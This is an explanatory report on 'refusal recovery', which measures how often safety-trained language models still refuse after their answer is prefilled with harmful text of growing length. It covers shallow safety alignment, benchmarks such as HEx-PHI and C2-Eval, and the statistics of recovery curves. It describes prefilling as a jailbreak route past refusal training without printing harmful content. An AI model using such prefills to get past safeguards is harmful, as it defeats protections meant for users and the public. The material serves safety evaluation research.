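# Refusal recovery as a function of harmful prefix length

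## What does it mean for a model to recover from a harmful start?

Refusal recovery occurs when a language model's answer begins to comply with a harmful request, but the model then stops and refuses. Whoever runs a model can often write the first words of its answer and have the model continue from them, and researchers use this to test safety training. They start the answer with harmful text, lengthen that text step by step, and record how often the model still refuses. They interpret the resulting curve as a measure of how deep safety training goes, meaning how far into an answer it still has an effect.

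### How an answer begins

A tokenizer converts a request to a language model into a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) formally describes a response as the result of repeating this draw. The model's only input at each step is the sequence so far, with no separate record of which tokens the model generated and which someone else inserted.

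A plain language model continues a single string of text, while a chat model continues a conversation made of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* explains this difference. It is published by Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for running open models. A chat template, which differs between models, turns the conversation into one sequence by putting the messages in order with markers between them. In the example in Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the answer starts directly after it. Some models don't use this marker.

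*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) calls the tokens between the user's prompt and the answer the "assistant header" and counts depth in tokens from there. Earlier work it cites found that when a request was harmful, the internal states of safety-trained models showed signs of refusal at this header, before the first word of the answer.

Models learn to refuse requests late in their development. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in text from across the web. They then post-train it, usually with a combination of methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards the model's own answers using a score learned from human judgements), and direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers). Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline requests its developer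 does not want it to fulfil.

### Prefilling

Prefilling means supplying the first tokens of the model's answer so that the model must continue from them. The supplied text goes at the start of the assistant's turn, which is left unfinished. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the example of supplying the opening characters of a structured data record, which lead the model to complete the record instead of chatting about it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for skipping preambles, fixing a format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Auditors also use prefilling, as in *AuditBench* (2026), a test bed for finding hidden behaviours in models, where an investigating agent can force a response to begin with text it chooses.

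According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude models from the 4.6 generation on now reject requests that prefill the final answer, while earlier models still accept them. Anthropic's stated reason is that better instruction following has made most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the former uses, so developers already knew that supplying a few words could get a model past a refusal. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still prefill it freely.

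### Why a safe first token can hide an unsafe continuation

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, set out the argument on which the whole test depends. The paper was influential: ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave it one of three Outstanding Paper awards. Let x be a harmful request, h a particular harmful answer to it, and h₁ the first token of that answer. Because the model produces one token at a time, the probability of the whole answer splits into two factors:

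P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

The two factors are the opening probability and the continuation probability. Safety training is supposed to make their product small, which it can do by shrinking either factor. Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case in which training sets the opening probability to 0 and leaves the continuation probability at 1. The product is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model never gives this answer to an ordinary request. But if someone supplies h₁, the opening probability no longer matters, and the model completes the harmful answer with probability 1.

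It may seem odd to ask what follows an event of probability zero. A language model, however, computes a next-token distribution after any sequence it receives, including sequences it would never write, so the continuation probability is well defined and a tester can observe it. (Real models assign every token at least a tiny probability. The exact zero is an idealisation.)

The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose one model has an opening probability of 0.01 and a continuation probability of 0.9, and another has 0.1 and 0.09. Both give the harmful answer with probability 0.009, so a test that only counts how often this answer appears cannot tell them apart. When the first token is supplied, the first model gives the harmful answer 90% of the time and the second gives it 9% of the time.

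The same split can be made after any number of tokens k, using the probability of the rest of h given its first k tokens. Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it changes the pretrained model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, just enough to induce a basic refusal. Deep alignment would keep the probability of the rest of h low for every k up to the length of the answer, or at least up to a sufficiently large k, so that the model can recover from a harmful start. This report uses the terms shallow and deep safety training. The two definitions are not exact opposites, because "shallow" describes where training changed the model's probabilities and "deep" describes how the model behaves once an answer has gone wrong. A low probability for the rest of h also doesn't guarantee recovery, since the model could depart from the exact wording of h and still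 write something just as harmful.

Depth here is measured only in tokens. Qi and colleagues mention another kind, whether safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning, and they do not present token depth as a complete defence. Co-author Prateek Mittal, in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, calls deep safety alignment necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient on its own.

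### How much rests on the opening words

A harmful request has many possible harmful answers, and shallow training has to block the openings of all of them. The easy way is to put nearly all the probability at the start of the answer on a few stock refusals. The chat models Qi and colleagues examined behaved much like this. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

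Those counts alone could reflect a habit of phrasing that doesn't affect safety, so Qi and colleagues ran a more direct test on pretrained models, which had received no refusal training. They prefilled each answer with a refusal phrase and let the model continue. GPT-4 then scored the result for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Without a prefilled phrase, the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. With a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate for the pretrained Gemma-7B fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma had rates of 0% and 2.1%, respectively, without prefilling.

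The rate depended on the wording. "I apologize" alone left Llama at 14.4%, and extending it to "I apologize, but I cannot" brought the rate down to 2.1%. "I cannot" alone did slightly worse than the apology, at 16.4%, so neither half of the longer phrase accounts for the low figure on its own. Qi and colleagues attribute the overall effect to ordinary pretraining text, from which a model learns that text that starts as a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Making a few opening words more likely would therefore produce most of the safety that a standard benchmark measures.

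The experiment shows that such a shortcut exists, but not whether real safety training takes it. Evidence on that question comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared each chat model with its pretrained version, token by token, along harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and found a much larger gap over the first few tokens than later on. When they forced the chat models to start from harmful text, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as that text grew longer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes an explanation for why the effects of training should concentrate at the start even though the model sees whole refusals.

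These 2024 results come from small models that their developers have long since replaced. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as "known to be shallow", but it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim, so it adds little independent support. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) has newer data on openings, from questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers, and in Qwen3-8B the tokens "I" and "As" did the same. Stock openings therefore persist in later models, but these data don't show whether the rest of the refusal still depends on them as heavily.

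Models sometimes start to comply and then refuse, even when nobody has forced the start of the response. The labelling guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has a category for refusals that agree to help, or even begin the task, in their first clause. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that a well-aligned model refuses immediately, and cites earlier work in which the first refusal token typically fell within the first 20 tokens. Models do still tend to refuse bluntly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found that 90% of refusals were explicit and only 3% delayed the refusal with an explanation.

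### From course-correction to a recovery rate

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, gave an early description of the problem shortly before the work of Qi and colleagues. Many jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around refusal training) aim only to make the model begin by agreeing to help. The survey argued that this opening makes further compliance more likely because models lack a "course-correction" ability. It suggested that they may lack this ability because fine-tuning changes the output distribution only over a short stretch at the start, so after a long enough opening the safety-trained model behaves much like its pretrained version.

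The survey proposed fine-tuning models on answers that begin by agreeing, then backtrack and refuse. Qi and colleagues built and tested training data of this kind, with refusals that follow the start of a harmful answer. The survey also suggested letting a model erase what it has written, and *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) later did this with a version of Llama-3-8B that can emit a reset marker and restart its answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model fails to backtrack from an unsafe answer. A simpler proposal was to filter out agreeing openings before they reach anyone, which avoids the need for recovery and leaves the model unchanged.

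Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, tested ten open models and found that they varied widely in how often they recovered from a harmful start. After ten tokens of a harmful answer, Llama3-Instruct 8B corrected itself in 96.35% of sampled continuations and Qwen2 1.5B in 12.6%. Recovery did not consistently improve with size, since the 7B version of Qwen2 reached 85.4% and the 72B version only 17.4%. The claim that models lack course-correction is therefore too sweeping, and recovery is better treated as a quantity to measure than as an ability that models have or lack.

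A harmful prefix is text inserted at the start of the model's answer that begins to comply with a harmful request. Its length in tokens is k, and k = 0 means there is no prefix. The model recovers if it then refuses or otherwise withholds the harmful content. The recovery rate R(k) is the share of harmful requests on which the model recovers, and the recovery curve plots R(k) against k. Xu and colleagues use a measure close to R(k), but they average over 20 sampled continuations for each request.

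Qi and colleagues, like many others, instead report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which a judge finds the continuation harmful. The ASR equals 1 − R(k) only if every continuation is either harmful or a recovery. A continuation that is nonsense lowers the ASR without raising the recovery rate.

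## How is a recovery curve measured, step by step?

Each point on a recovery curve is an average over requests and over sampled continuations. Take n harmful requests and, for each request xᵢ, one harmful answer hᵢ. The first k tokens of hᵢ form the harmful prefix. The model continues from that prefix b times, and a judge (a rule, a classifier or another language model) gives each continuation cᵢⱼ a score J(cᵢⱼ), which is 1 if the model recovered and 0 if it did not. The measured recovery rate is

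R(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1/b) Σⱼ J(cᵢⱼ) ]

The inner average estimates the probability that the model recovers on one request after k tokens, and the outer average runs over the requests. A model can therefore have an R(k) of 50% because it recovers half the time on every request, or because it always recovers on half of the requests and never on the others. These two cases can't be distinguished with a single continuation per request (b = 1).

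### The procedure

A tester who wants the whole curve works through these steps:

1. Choose the harmful requests, usually from a published benchmark.
2. Obtain one long harmful answer to each request, either from a model that will write it or from an existing dataset.
3. Choose a grid of lengths, such as 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens, and cut every answer at each length.
4. Prefill the model's answer with the prefix, directly after the assistant header.
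5. Sample one or more continuations, with the same sampling settings and the same limit on new tokens throughout.
6. Have the judge score every continuation, average the scores at each length, and plot the averages against k.

The prefix has to follow the assistant header, or the model would treat it as text from the user. This requires control over the markers between turns, which many closed models restrict, so Xu and colleagues tested only open models.

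An answer cut at exactly k tokens often stops mid-sentence. The model may then finish the sentence before refusing, which uses up part of the limit on new tokens. Xu and colleagues cut harmful answers at punctuation marks to build their training data, but their benchmark cuts at fixed token counts. Tokenizers differ, so 40 tokens can be slightly different amounts of text for different models.

The grid should include k = 0. Without it, a low recovery rate at ten tokens could come from a model that refuses ordinary harmful requests but fails to recover after a prefix, or from one that seldom refuses at all.

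R(k) also depends on the sampling settings, not only on the model. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. Suppose that after some prefix the model gives 90% probability to a token that continues the harmful answer and 10% to a token that starts a refusal. With p = 0.6, top-p sampling keeps only the more likely token, so the model never starts a refusal at this point, whereas without the cut-off it would do so one time in ten.

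*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against removing randomness by setting the temperature to zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In the paper's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Its average score is 2/3 when it samples its answers. At temperature zero, it is right on every question where that probability exceeds 1/2, and its score rises to 3/4. A recovery rate would shift in the same way if a single token decided whether the model refused or complied.

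Another way to avoid sampling is to measure the probability of typical refusal words immediately after the prefix. Xu and colleagues did this for eight words, such as "sorry" and "however", but they call the result a weak indicator of whether the model will correct itself. A model can start a refusal with other words or several sentences later.

### Why the requests and answers stay the same at every length

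Only the prefix length should change along the horizontal axis, because the curve is meant to show the effect of a longer harmful prefix. Suppose a model recovers on 90% of requests about one kind of harm and 30% of requests about another, whatever the prefix length. If the first kind makes up 70% of the requests at k = 10 but only 30% at k = 40, then R(10) is 72% and R(40) is 48%. The curve falls by 24 points even though prefix length has no effect.

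Xu and colleagues found that Llama2-Chat 7B's recovery rate varied noticeably by harm type and was higher for the categories they rated severe or medium than for the mildest ones, such as insults and copyright violations. They suggest that the model's safety training concentrated on the more serious categories.

Short harmful answers can unintentionally change which requests are measured at each prefix length k. A 30-token answer cannot supply a 40-token prefix, so its request is missing from the later points on the curve, and the remaining requests may be easier or harder than the missing ones. The simplest remedy is to use only requests whose harmful answers are longer than the largest k.

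Every prefix length should also use the same set of harmful answers, because one answer might open with a few polite sentences and another might go straight to instructions. If the prefixes come from the same answer, the 20-token prefix is just the 10-token prefix plus tokens 11 to 20. Even then, the curve doesn't completely isolate length, because the later parts of an answer are usually more specific than its opening.

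### The original experiment

Qi and colleagues took all 330 requests in HEx-PHI and generated harmful answers to them with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo whose safety training they had undone by fine-tuning. They named the request–answer pairs Harmful HEx-PHI. They then gave each chat model the request and the first k tokens of the answer, and sampled the rest at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.6. They counted a continuation as a successful attack only if GPT-4 scored it 5 for harmfulness, as in their refusal-phrase experiment.

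For Llama-2-7B-Chat they give these attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Prefix length k | ASR | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 51.5% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 2.5 |
| 40 | 57.0% | 0.4 |

Without a prefix, the same model's rate was 0% in one experiment and 1.5% in another. Almost all of the increase happens early. The first five prefix tokens add about 8 percentage points each, the next five add 1.9, the next ten add 0.5, and the last twenty add less than 0.05.

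At 40 tokens, 43% of continuations scored below 5, but some of these may not have been refusals. The recovery rate at 40 tokens is therefore at most 43%, assuming the judge never gave a 5 to a continuation in which the model recovered.

### C2-Eval

Xu and colleagues designed their benchmark, C2-Eval, to measure recovery directly. They started from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of requests with answers written by Llama-family models and labelled safe or unsafe. They kept the 58,435 entries whose request contained "how" or "what" and which had at least one unsafe answer of more than 80 tokens. They set 50,000 aside to make training data and drew 500 of the rest at random for the benchmark. The longest prefix is 80 tokens, so every point on the curve uses the same 500 requests.

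For each request and each k, the model writes b = 20 continuations of at most m = 32 new tokens, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.7. GPT-4o then decides, yes or no, whether the model corrected course. The score for one prefix is the share of its 20 continuations with a correction:

Corr = (number of corrected continuations) / b

Corr@k is the average of this score over the 500 requests, so it equals R(k) with n = 500, b = 20 and a scoring window of 32 tokens. A second score averages over eight prefix lengths:

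Corr_mean = (Corr@10 + Corr@20 + … + Corr@80) / 8

A full curve takes 500 × 20 × 8 = 80,000 continuations per model. The judging was still cheap, as Xu and colleagues report spending about $580 in total on GPT-4o.

Corr@10 and Corr_mean have been published for ten models. The last column in the table below is calculated from those two values and gives the average for prefixes of 20 to 80 tokens.

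| Model | Corr@10 (%) | Corr_mean (%) | Average for k = 20 to 80 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | 96.35 | 96.31 | 96.3 |
| Phi-3 Small 7B | 95.40 | 89.15 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.40 | 85.47 | 85.5 |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 66.60 | 61.63 | 60.9 |
| ChatGLM4 9B | 55.55 | 38.91 | 36.5 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 31.00 | 21.40 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.40 | 18.15 | 18.3 |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 15.95 | 15.14 | 15.0 |
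| Qwen2 1.5B | 12.60 | 13.02 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 21.00 | 10.26 | 8.7 |

The averages range from 10% to 96%, with few near the middle. Nine of the ten models had received safety training. The exception, Vicuna, was fine-tuned on user conversations, apparently without any safety data. Three of the safety-trained models score more than 40 points below Llama2-Chat on Corr@10. C2-Eval has no k = 0 point, so we can't tell from these scores alone how much of a low rate is due to the prefix.

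Measuring at a single prefix length can also give a misleading ranking. After ten tokens, Qwen2 0.5B recovers more often than Vicuna and two larger Qwen2 models, but it ranks last when longer prefixes are included. ChatGLM4 loses 19 points between the first column and the last, while Llama3-Instruct loses none.

Xu and colleagues report that the recovery rate for Llama2-Chat and Vicuna first fell and then rose as k increased, although they had expected more harmful text to make recovery harder. They suggest that a longer prefix may make the harm more obvious, and that some models may add a correction or warning only after giving the harmful content. When they allowed longer continuations, they found more corrections at every k, and both curves still trended upwards. But the share of corrections that came before the model had completed the harmful answer fell almost steadily as k grew. So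 at least part of the rise consists of late corrections, which do little good if the model has already given the harmful content.

For Qwen2 1.5B, 7B and 72B, Corr_mean is higher than Corr@10, so each model's rate must have been higher than its Corr@10 at some longer prefix. The differences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 points, which are too small to be evidence of a real rise without an estimate of the sampling error.

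### How large the sampling error is

The 330 requests in HEx-PHI stand in for a much larger range of harmful requests, and a different 330 would have given a somewhat different rate. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a larger, unseen population. If each question gets a score of 0 or 1, and a share p of them score 1, the standard error of p is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

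The standard error for the 57.0% at 40 tokens is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 330) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 52% to 62%.

The ASR rose by 0.9 points between 20 and 40 tokens. If the two rates came from separate sets of requests, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.7² + 2.7²), or about 3.9 points after rounding, and the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 8.5. Both this rise and the 4.6-point rise between 10 and 20 tokens are well within noise. The 9.4-point rise between 5 and 10 tokens is about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. The data support a steep rise over the first ten tokens, after which the true curve could be flat or still rising slowly.

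The formula describes an idealised case, because HEx-PHI isn't a random sample. Its 330 requests are also grouped into 11 categories, and if the model tends to recover on all the requests in a category or on none of them, they carry less information than 330 unrelated requests would. Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for grouping in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Correcting for grouping matters for claims about kinds of harm that HEx-PHI doesn't cover, but is unnecessary for claims about the same 11 categories.

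### Why repeated runs do not remove the error

Qi and colleagues report 57.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across three runs. Every run used the same 330 requests, so the 0.4 reflects only randomness in the sampled continuations and the judge's scores. Unlike the 2.7 points, it doesn't include variation from the choice of requests.

The total variance is the sum of these two sources. Write rᵢ for the model's probability of scoring 1 on request i. If the tester samples K continuations per request, then following Miller the variance of the average is

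Var = ( Var(rᵢ) + E[rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)] / K ) / n

The first term comes from differences between requests and the second from chance within a request. A larger K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the rᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 when K = 1. Compared with one continuation per request, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of continuations can cut it by more than two thirds. With 330 requests, the standard error would fall from 2.75 points at K = 1 to no lower than about 1.6.

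In the extreme case, each rᵢ is 0 or 1. Every run then gives the same result, so the standard deviation across runs is zero, but the standard error is still 2.7 points.

The published figures allow a rough split for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Pooled over the four prefix lengths, the standard deviation across runs is about 1.6 points. If one run has a total standard error of 2.7, the choice of requests accounts for about √(2.7² − 1.6²) = 2.2 points. Averaging three runs brings the total down to about 2.4, and infinitely many would bring it to 2.2. (These estimates are imprecise, since each standard deviation rests on only three runs. The variation from 0.4 to 2.5 in the published values shows how unstable they are.)

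Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two sources data noise and prediction noise, and criticises leading benchmarks for reporting only prediction noise, the spread across runs. That spread is the right measure if one cares only about these particular questions, which is rarely the case with harmful requests.

The opposite mistake, a standard error that is too small, is possible with C2-Eval, which has 20 continuations for each of 500 prefixes, or 10,000 at each length. Treating them all as independent gives Llama2-Chat's 66.6% a standard error of 0.5 points. But continuations of the same prefix tend to turn out alike. If they always did, there would be only 500 independent observations and the standard error would be 2.1 points. The true standard error is somewhere between the two. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, handles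 this by resampling whole questions together with all their answers. Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that those in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

By the same calculation, the standard error for Qwen2 72B at ten tokens is at most 1.7 points, so its 0.8-point increase at longer prefixes could easily be due to chance. Llama2-Chat's later rise has some further support because it persisted when the scoring window changed. However, those tests used the same 500 requests.

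### Comparing two lengths on the same requests

Keeping the requests fixed also makes the steps between lengths more precise. Some requests are hard for a model at every length, and others are easy at every length. When the tester subtracts the score at one length from the score at another, request by request, this shared difficulty cancels out. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

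where A and B are the scores on a request at the two lengths. With separate sets of requests the covariance is zero. With the same requests it is normally positive, and the error shrinks.

With one continuation per request, a comparison between two prefix lengths depends only on the requests whose outcome changes. The 0.9-point step from 20 to 40 tokens corresponds to a net change of about 3 of the 330 requests. If 3 changed from safe to harmful and none changed back, the standard error of the step is about 0.5 points. If 33 became harmful and 30 became safe, it is about 2.4 points. Both are smaller than the 3.9 points that would apply if each length were tested on separate requests, but the step isn't significant in either case. Even in the first case, if changes in both directions were equally likely, all three would be toward harmful one time in eight. The published averages don't show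 which of these happened, so readers can't run the paired test unless a paper also publishes the outcome for every request at every length.

Pairing works best with repeated sampling. Wang compares models on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, at an accuracy of about 50%. An unpaired test with one answer per problem needs a difference of 11 points for significance. Pairing alone lowers that to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes most of the variation between questions, which leaves mainly the chance variation in individual answers, and averaging reduces that. Wang compares different models, but a comparison of two prefix lengths on one model should benefit similarly, or more if the same requests are hard for the model at both lengths. The 20 continuations per request in C2-Eval therefore help more in estimating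 the shape of a curve than its overall height.

Testing a full grid of lengths also makes it easy to report only the differences that look significant. Eight lengths give 28 pairs of points, and a 5% test would flag 1.4 of those pairs on average even if length had no effect. For comparisons between models, *evalci* adjusts the significance tests for the total number of pairs, including any that go unreported. The same adjustment suits a search for the length at which a curve bends.

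Some discrepancies between curves are too large for sampling error to explain. Both research groups tested the 7B chat version of Llama 2 with ten-token prefixes. Xu and colleagues measured a recovery rate of 66.6%. Qi and colleagues measured an ASR of 51.5%, which implies a recovery rate of at most 48.5% if no recovered answer scored a 5. The gap of 18 points is about five standard errors. The two experiments used different requests, sampling settings and judges, and different models to write the harmful answers. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

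## Where does the harmful text come from, and does its source change the result?

Safety-trained models rarely write long harmful answers, so testers use a stock phrase as the prefix, take one from a public dataset, or generate one with a model whose safety training has been removed. The source limits how long a prefix can be and affects its style and content.

### The sources in use

The simplest harmful prefix is a short phrase that agrees to help and is the same for every request. It has only a few tokens, so it yields a single point near the left end of the curve, and it contains no harmful detail. The result also depends on the phrase's wording, which could matter as much here as it did for refusal phrases. Developers may have trained their models against the best-known phrases, in which case recovery after one of them would be weak evidence of recovery after other openings.

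Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open models on four benchmarks. They tailored nearly every opening to the request and the model on two benchmarks, and used the same fixed phrase for nearly every request on the other two. Their counts for five of the models imply that the tailored openings changed a safety classifier's verdict on 34% to 59% of requests, and the fixed phrase on 2% to 12%. But the benchmarks contain different requests and the tailored openings were generally longer, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

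Answers from another altered model allow longer prefixes. Qi and colleagues used an altered GPT-3.5 Turbo to build one such set, Harmful HEx-PHI. Every tested model gets the same text, which makes models easier to compare, but all the answers share one model's style. With only one answer per request, a tester also can't tell whether the request is hard to recover from or the answer has an unusually effective opening. The same limitation applies to the divergence that Qi and colleagues measured along these answers.

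An altered copy of the tested model would write in a style closer to the model's own. Qi and colleagues used such a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to write harmful answers to 256 requests, but they used these answers for training and took the test prefixes from GPT-3.5. Using separate sources was useful because a model that had only learned to react to the copy's phrasing would have improved little on the test. If altered copies wrote the test prefixes, each model would need its own set. A weaker model's copy might write vaguer answers, so differences in the models' results could partly come from differences in the prefixes.

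Llama-family models wrote the prefixes in C2-Eval, so the prefixes may resemble Llama2-Chat's own output more than that of Qwen2 or ChatGLM4. This could raise or lower Llama2-Chat's rank relative to the other two.

For prefixes of hundreds or thousands of tokens, *Any-Depth Alignment* used an altered GPT model, which gave harmful answers to every request in four benchmarks. These are the lengths of its answers in tokens:

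| Benchmark | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3,139 | 3,620 | 4,240 | 3,761 |
| JailbreakBench | 3,011 | 3,573 | 4,158 | 3,742 |
| StrongREJECT | 2,933 | 3,496 | 4,165 | 3,592 |
| HEx-PHI | 3,019 | 3,655 | 4,413 | 3,819 |

At least three quarters of the answers to each benchmark are long enough for the paper's longest prefixes, which are 2,500 tokens. The published statistics don't include the minimum answer length, so some requests may be missing from the results for the longest prefixes.

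The paper's detector is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state at an assistant header inserted mid-answer. The same altered GPT wrote all the harmful examples used to train it, while the benign examples came from two public datasets. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise the altered GPT's style as well as harm, and its near-perfect results on prefixes by the same GPT can't rule this out. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the detector also detected harmful answers that the tested models wrote themselves in response to adversarial prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, it cut the average success rate of four such attacks from over 50% to 2%.

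### Why length is not the amount of harm

Prefix length is the number of tokens, regardless of what they contain. Fifty tokens are little more than 1% of a 3,700-token answer, and long answers often open with general remarks. In one sample from the altered GPT, roughly the first 70 words restate the request and outline what will follow, so a 50-token prefix from that answer would contain no instructions. A 50-token prefix from a short, direct answer could already contain substantial harmful detail.

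A model can continue a harmful prefix even when the prefix contains little detail. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that Claude continued from prefixes of 100 to 200 tokens that contained only "generic or placeholder harmful content", in some cases for more than 4,000 tokens. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't compare them with more specific prefixes of the same length.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a tester has two sets of answers to the same requests. Harmful detail starts after 60 tokens in set A and after 10 tokens in set B. Let d be the number of tokens of harmful detail in the prefix, and suppose the model recovers 90% of the time when d = 0, with the rate halving for every 20 tokens of detail:

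R = 0.9 × 2^(−d/20)

| k | d in set A | R(k) in set A | d in set B | R(k) in set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 20 | 0 | 90% | 10 | 64% |
| 40 | 0 | 90% | 30 | 32% |
| 80 | 20 | 45% | 70 | 8% |

A tester who used only set A would conclude that the model recovers reliably after 40 tokens, while one who used only set B would conclude that the same model usually fails. The two curves would coincide if plotted against detail (d). If they coincided when plotted against length (k) instead, recovery would depend on length rather than detail. The order of the curves could also be reversed, because explicit detail might make the harm easier to recognise. Xu and colleagues suggested this explanation when they found that recovery rose with prefix length.

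To run this comparison on real answers, someone would have to mark where the harmful detail starts, and reasonable people could disagree. Even then, d weights all detail equally, however harmful it is.

### How inserted text differs from the model's own

A prefix may also be unlike anything the tested model would write. One way to measure this is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the prefix:

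L = (1/k) Σₜ log P(hₜ | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The average probability per token is more informative than the total probability, because any long text has a tiny total probability. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole prefix has a probability of about one in a million, even though no single token is surprising. At 0.2 per token, which might be typical of an unfamiliar style, it would be about one in 100 trillion. Safety training complicates the measurement by making the first harmful tokens improbable in any style. Comparing two sources on the later tokens as well would help separate the effect of style from that of refusal training.

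Whether the mismatch matters depends on the attack. An attacker who can prefill the model's response can use text from any source, so the results for the most effective prefixes are the relevant ones. In a prompt-based jailbreak, the model writes the harmful opening itself, so prefixes that resemble its own writing are more representative.

Cutting the prefix mid-sentence creates another mismatch, since a model seldom starts a refusal mid-sentence. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) cut some of their inserted text this way so that models would continue it. They first tested whether 75 combinations of model and provider would extend an unfinished sentence, and only 23 did so in all three trials. The others sometimes started afresh or repeated the supplied text. In a recovery test, a model that starts afresh could give its usual refusal at every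 k, which would produce a high, flat recovery curve without the model ever continuing from the prefix.

### Do models notice inserted text?

Wang and colleagues define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or edited. A model with this ability might disown an inserted harmful prefix and refuse, which would count as a recovery. It might recover less often from a harmful opening it wrote itself. In one example, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned earlier assistant messages admitting to fraud and refused to help further.

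Let a(k) be the share of prefixes of length k that the model notices, R₁ its recovery rate when it notices and R₀ its recovery rate when it doesn't. Then

R(k) = a(k) × R₁ + (1 − a(k)) × R₀

Suppose R₁ is 90%, R₀ is 40%, and a(k) rises from 10% at 10 tokens to 50% at 80 tokens because longer prefixes contain more clues. R(k) then rises from 45% to 65%, even though the model is no better at recovering from text it takes to be its own.

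To measure whether models notice inserted text, Wang and colleagues mostly used harmless questions, because a model may refuse to continue harmful text without noticing that someone else inserted it. They wrote 1,527 questions with two options each and, for each model, kept those on which it chose the same option in all seven rephrasings. They then inserted text that argued for one option and recorded whether the model finally chose the other. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

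When researchers inserted text that opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 reported the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was placed. It never reported an insertion in its own unaltered text. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, hardly ever reported insertions.

A model's accuracy at detecting inserted text was only weakly correlated (0.08) with how often it went against that text. When the researchers prefilled the start of the visible answer, Claude Opus 4.5 reported the insertion but still followed it in 28% of trials, and went against it without reporting it in 12%. If the same holds for harmful prefixes, R₁ and R₀ are close together and awareness changes the curve very little. However, models noticed and resisted insertions more often when the researchers warned them that text might be inserted, so awareness may sometimes affect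 behaviour.

The same study has the most direct evidence on whether the author of a prefix matters. Wang and colleagues had other models reword text that the tested model had written, keeping its position and arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It had almost no effect on resistance across the models as a whole, but there was at least one large exception. With a prefilled visible answer, Gemini 3 Flash resisted reworded text 21 percentage points less often than its own.

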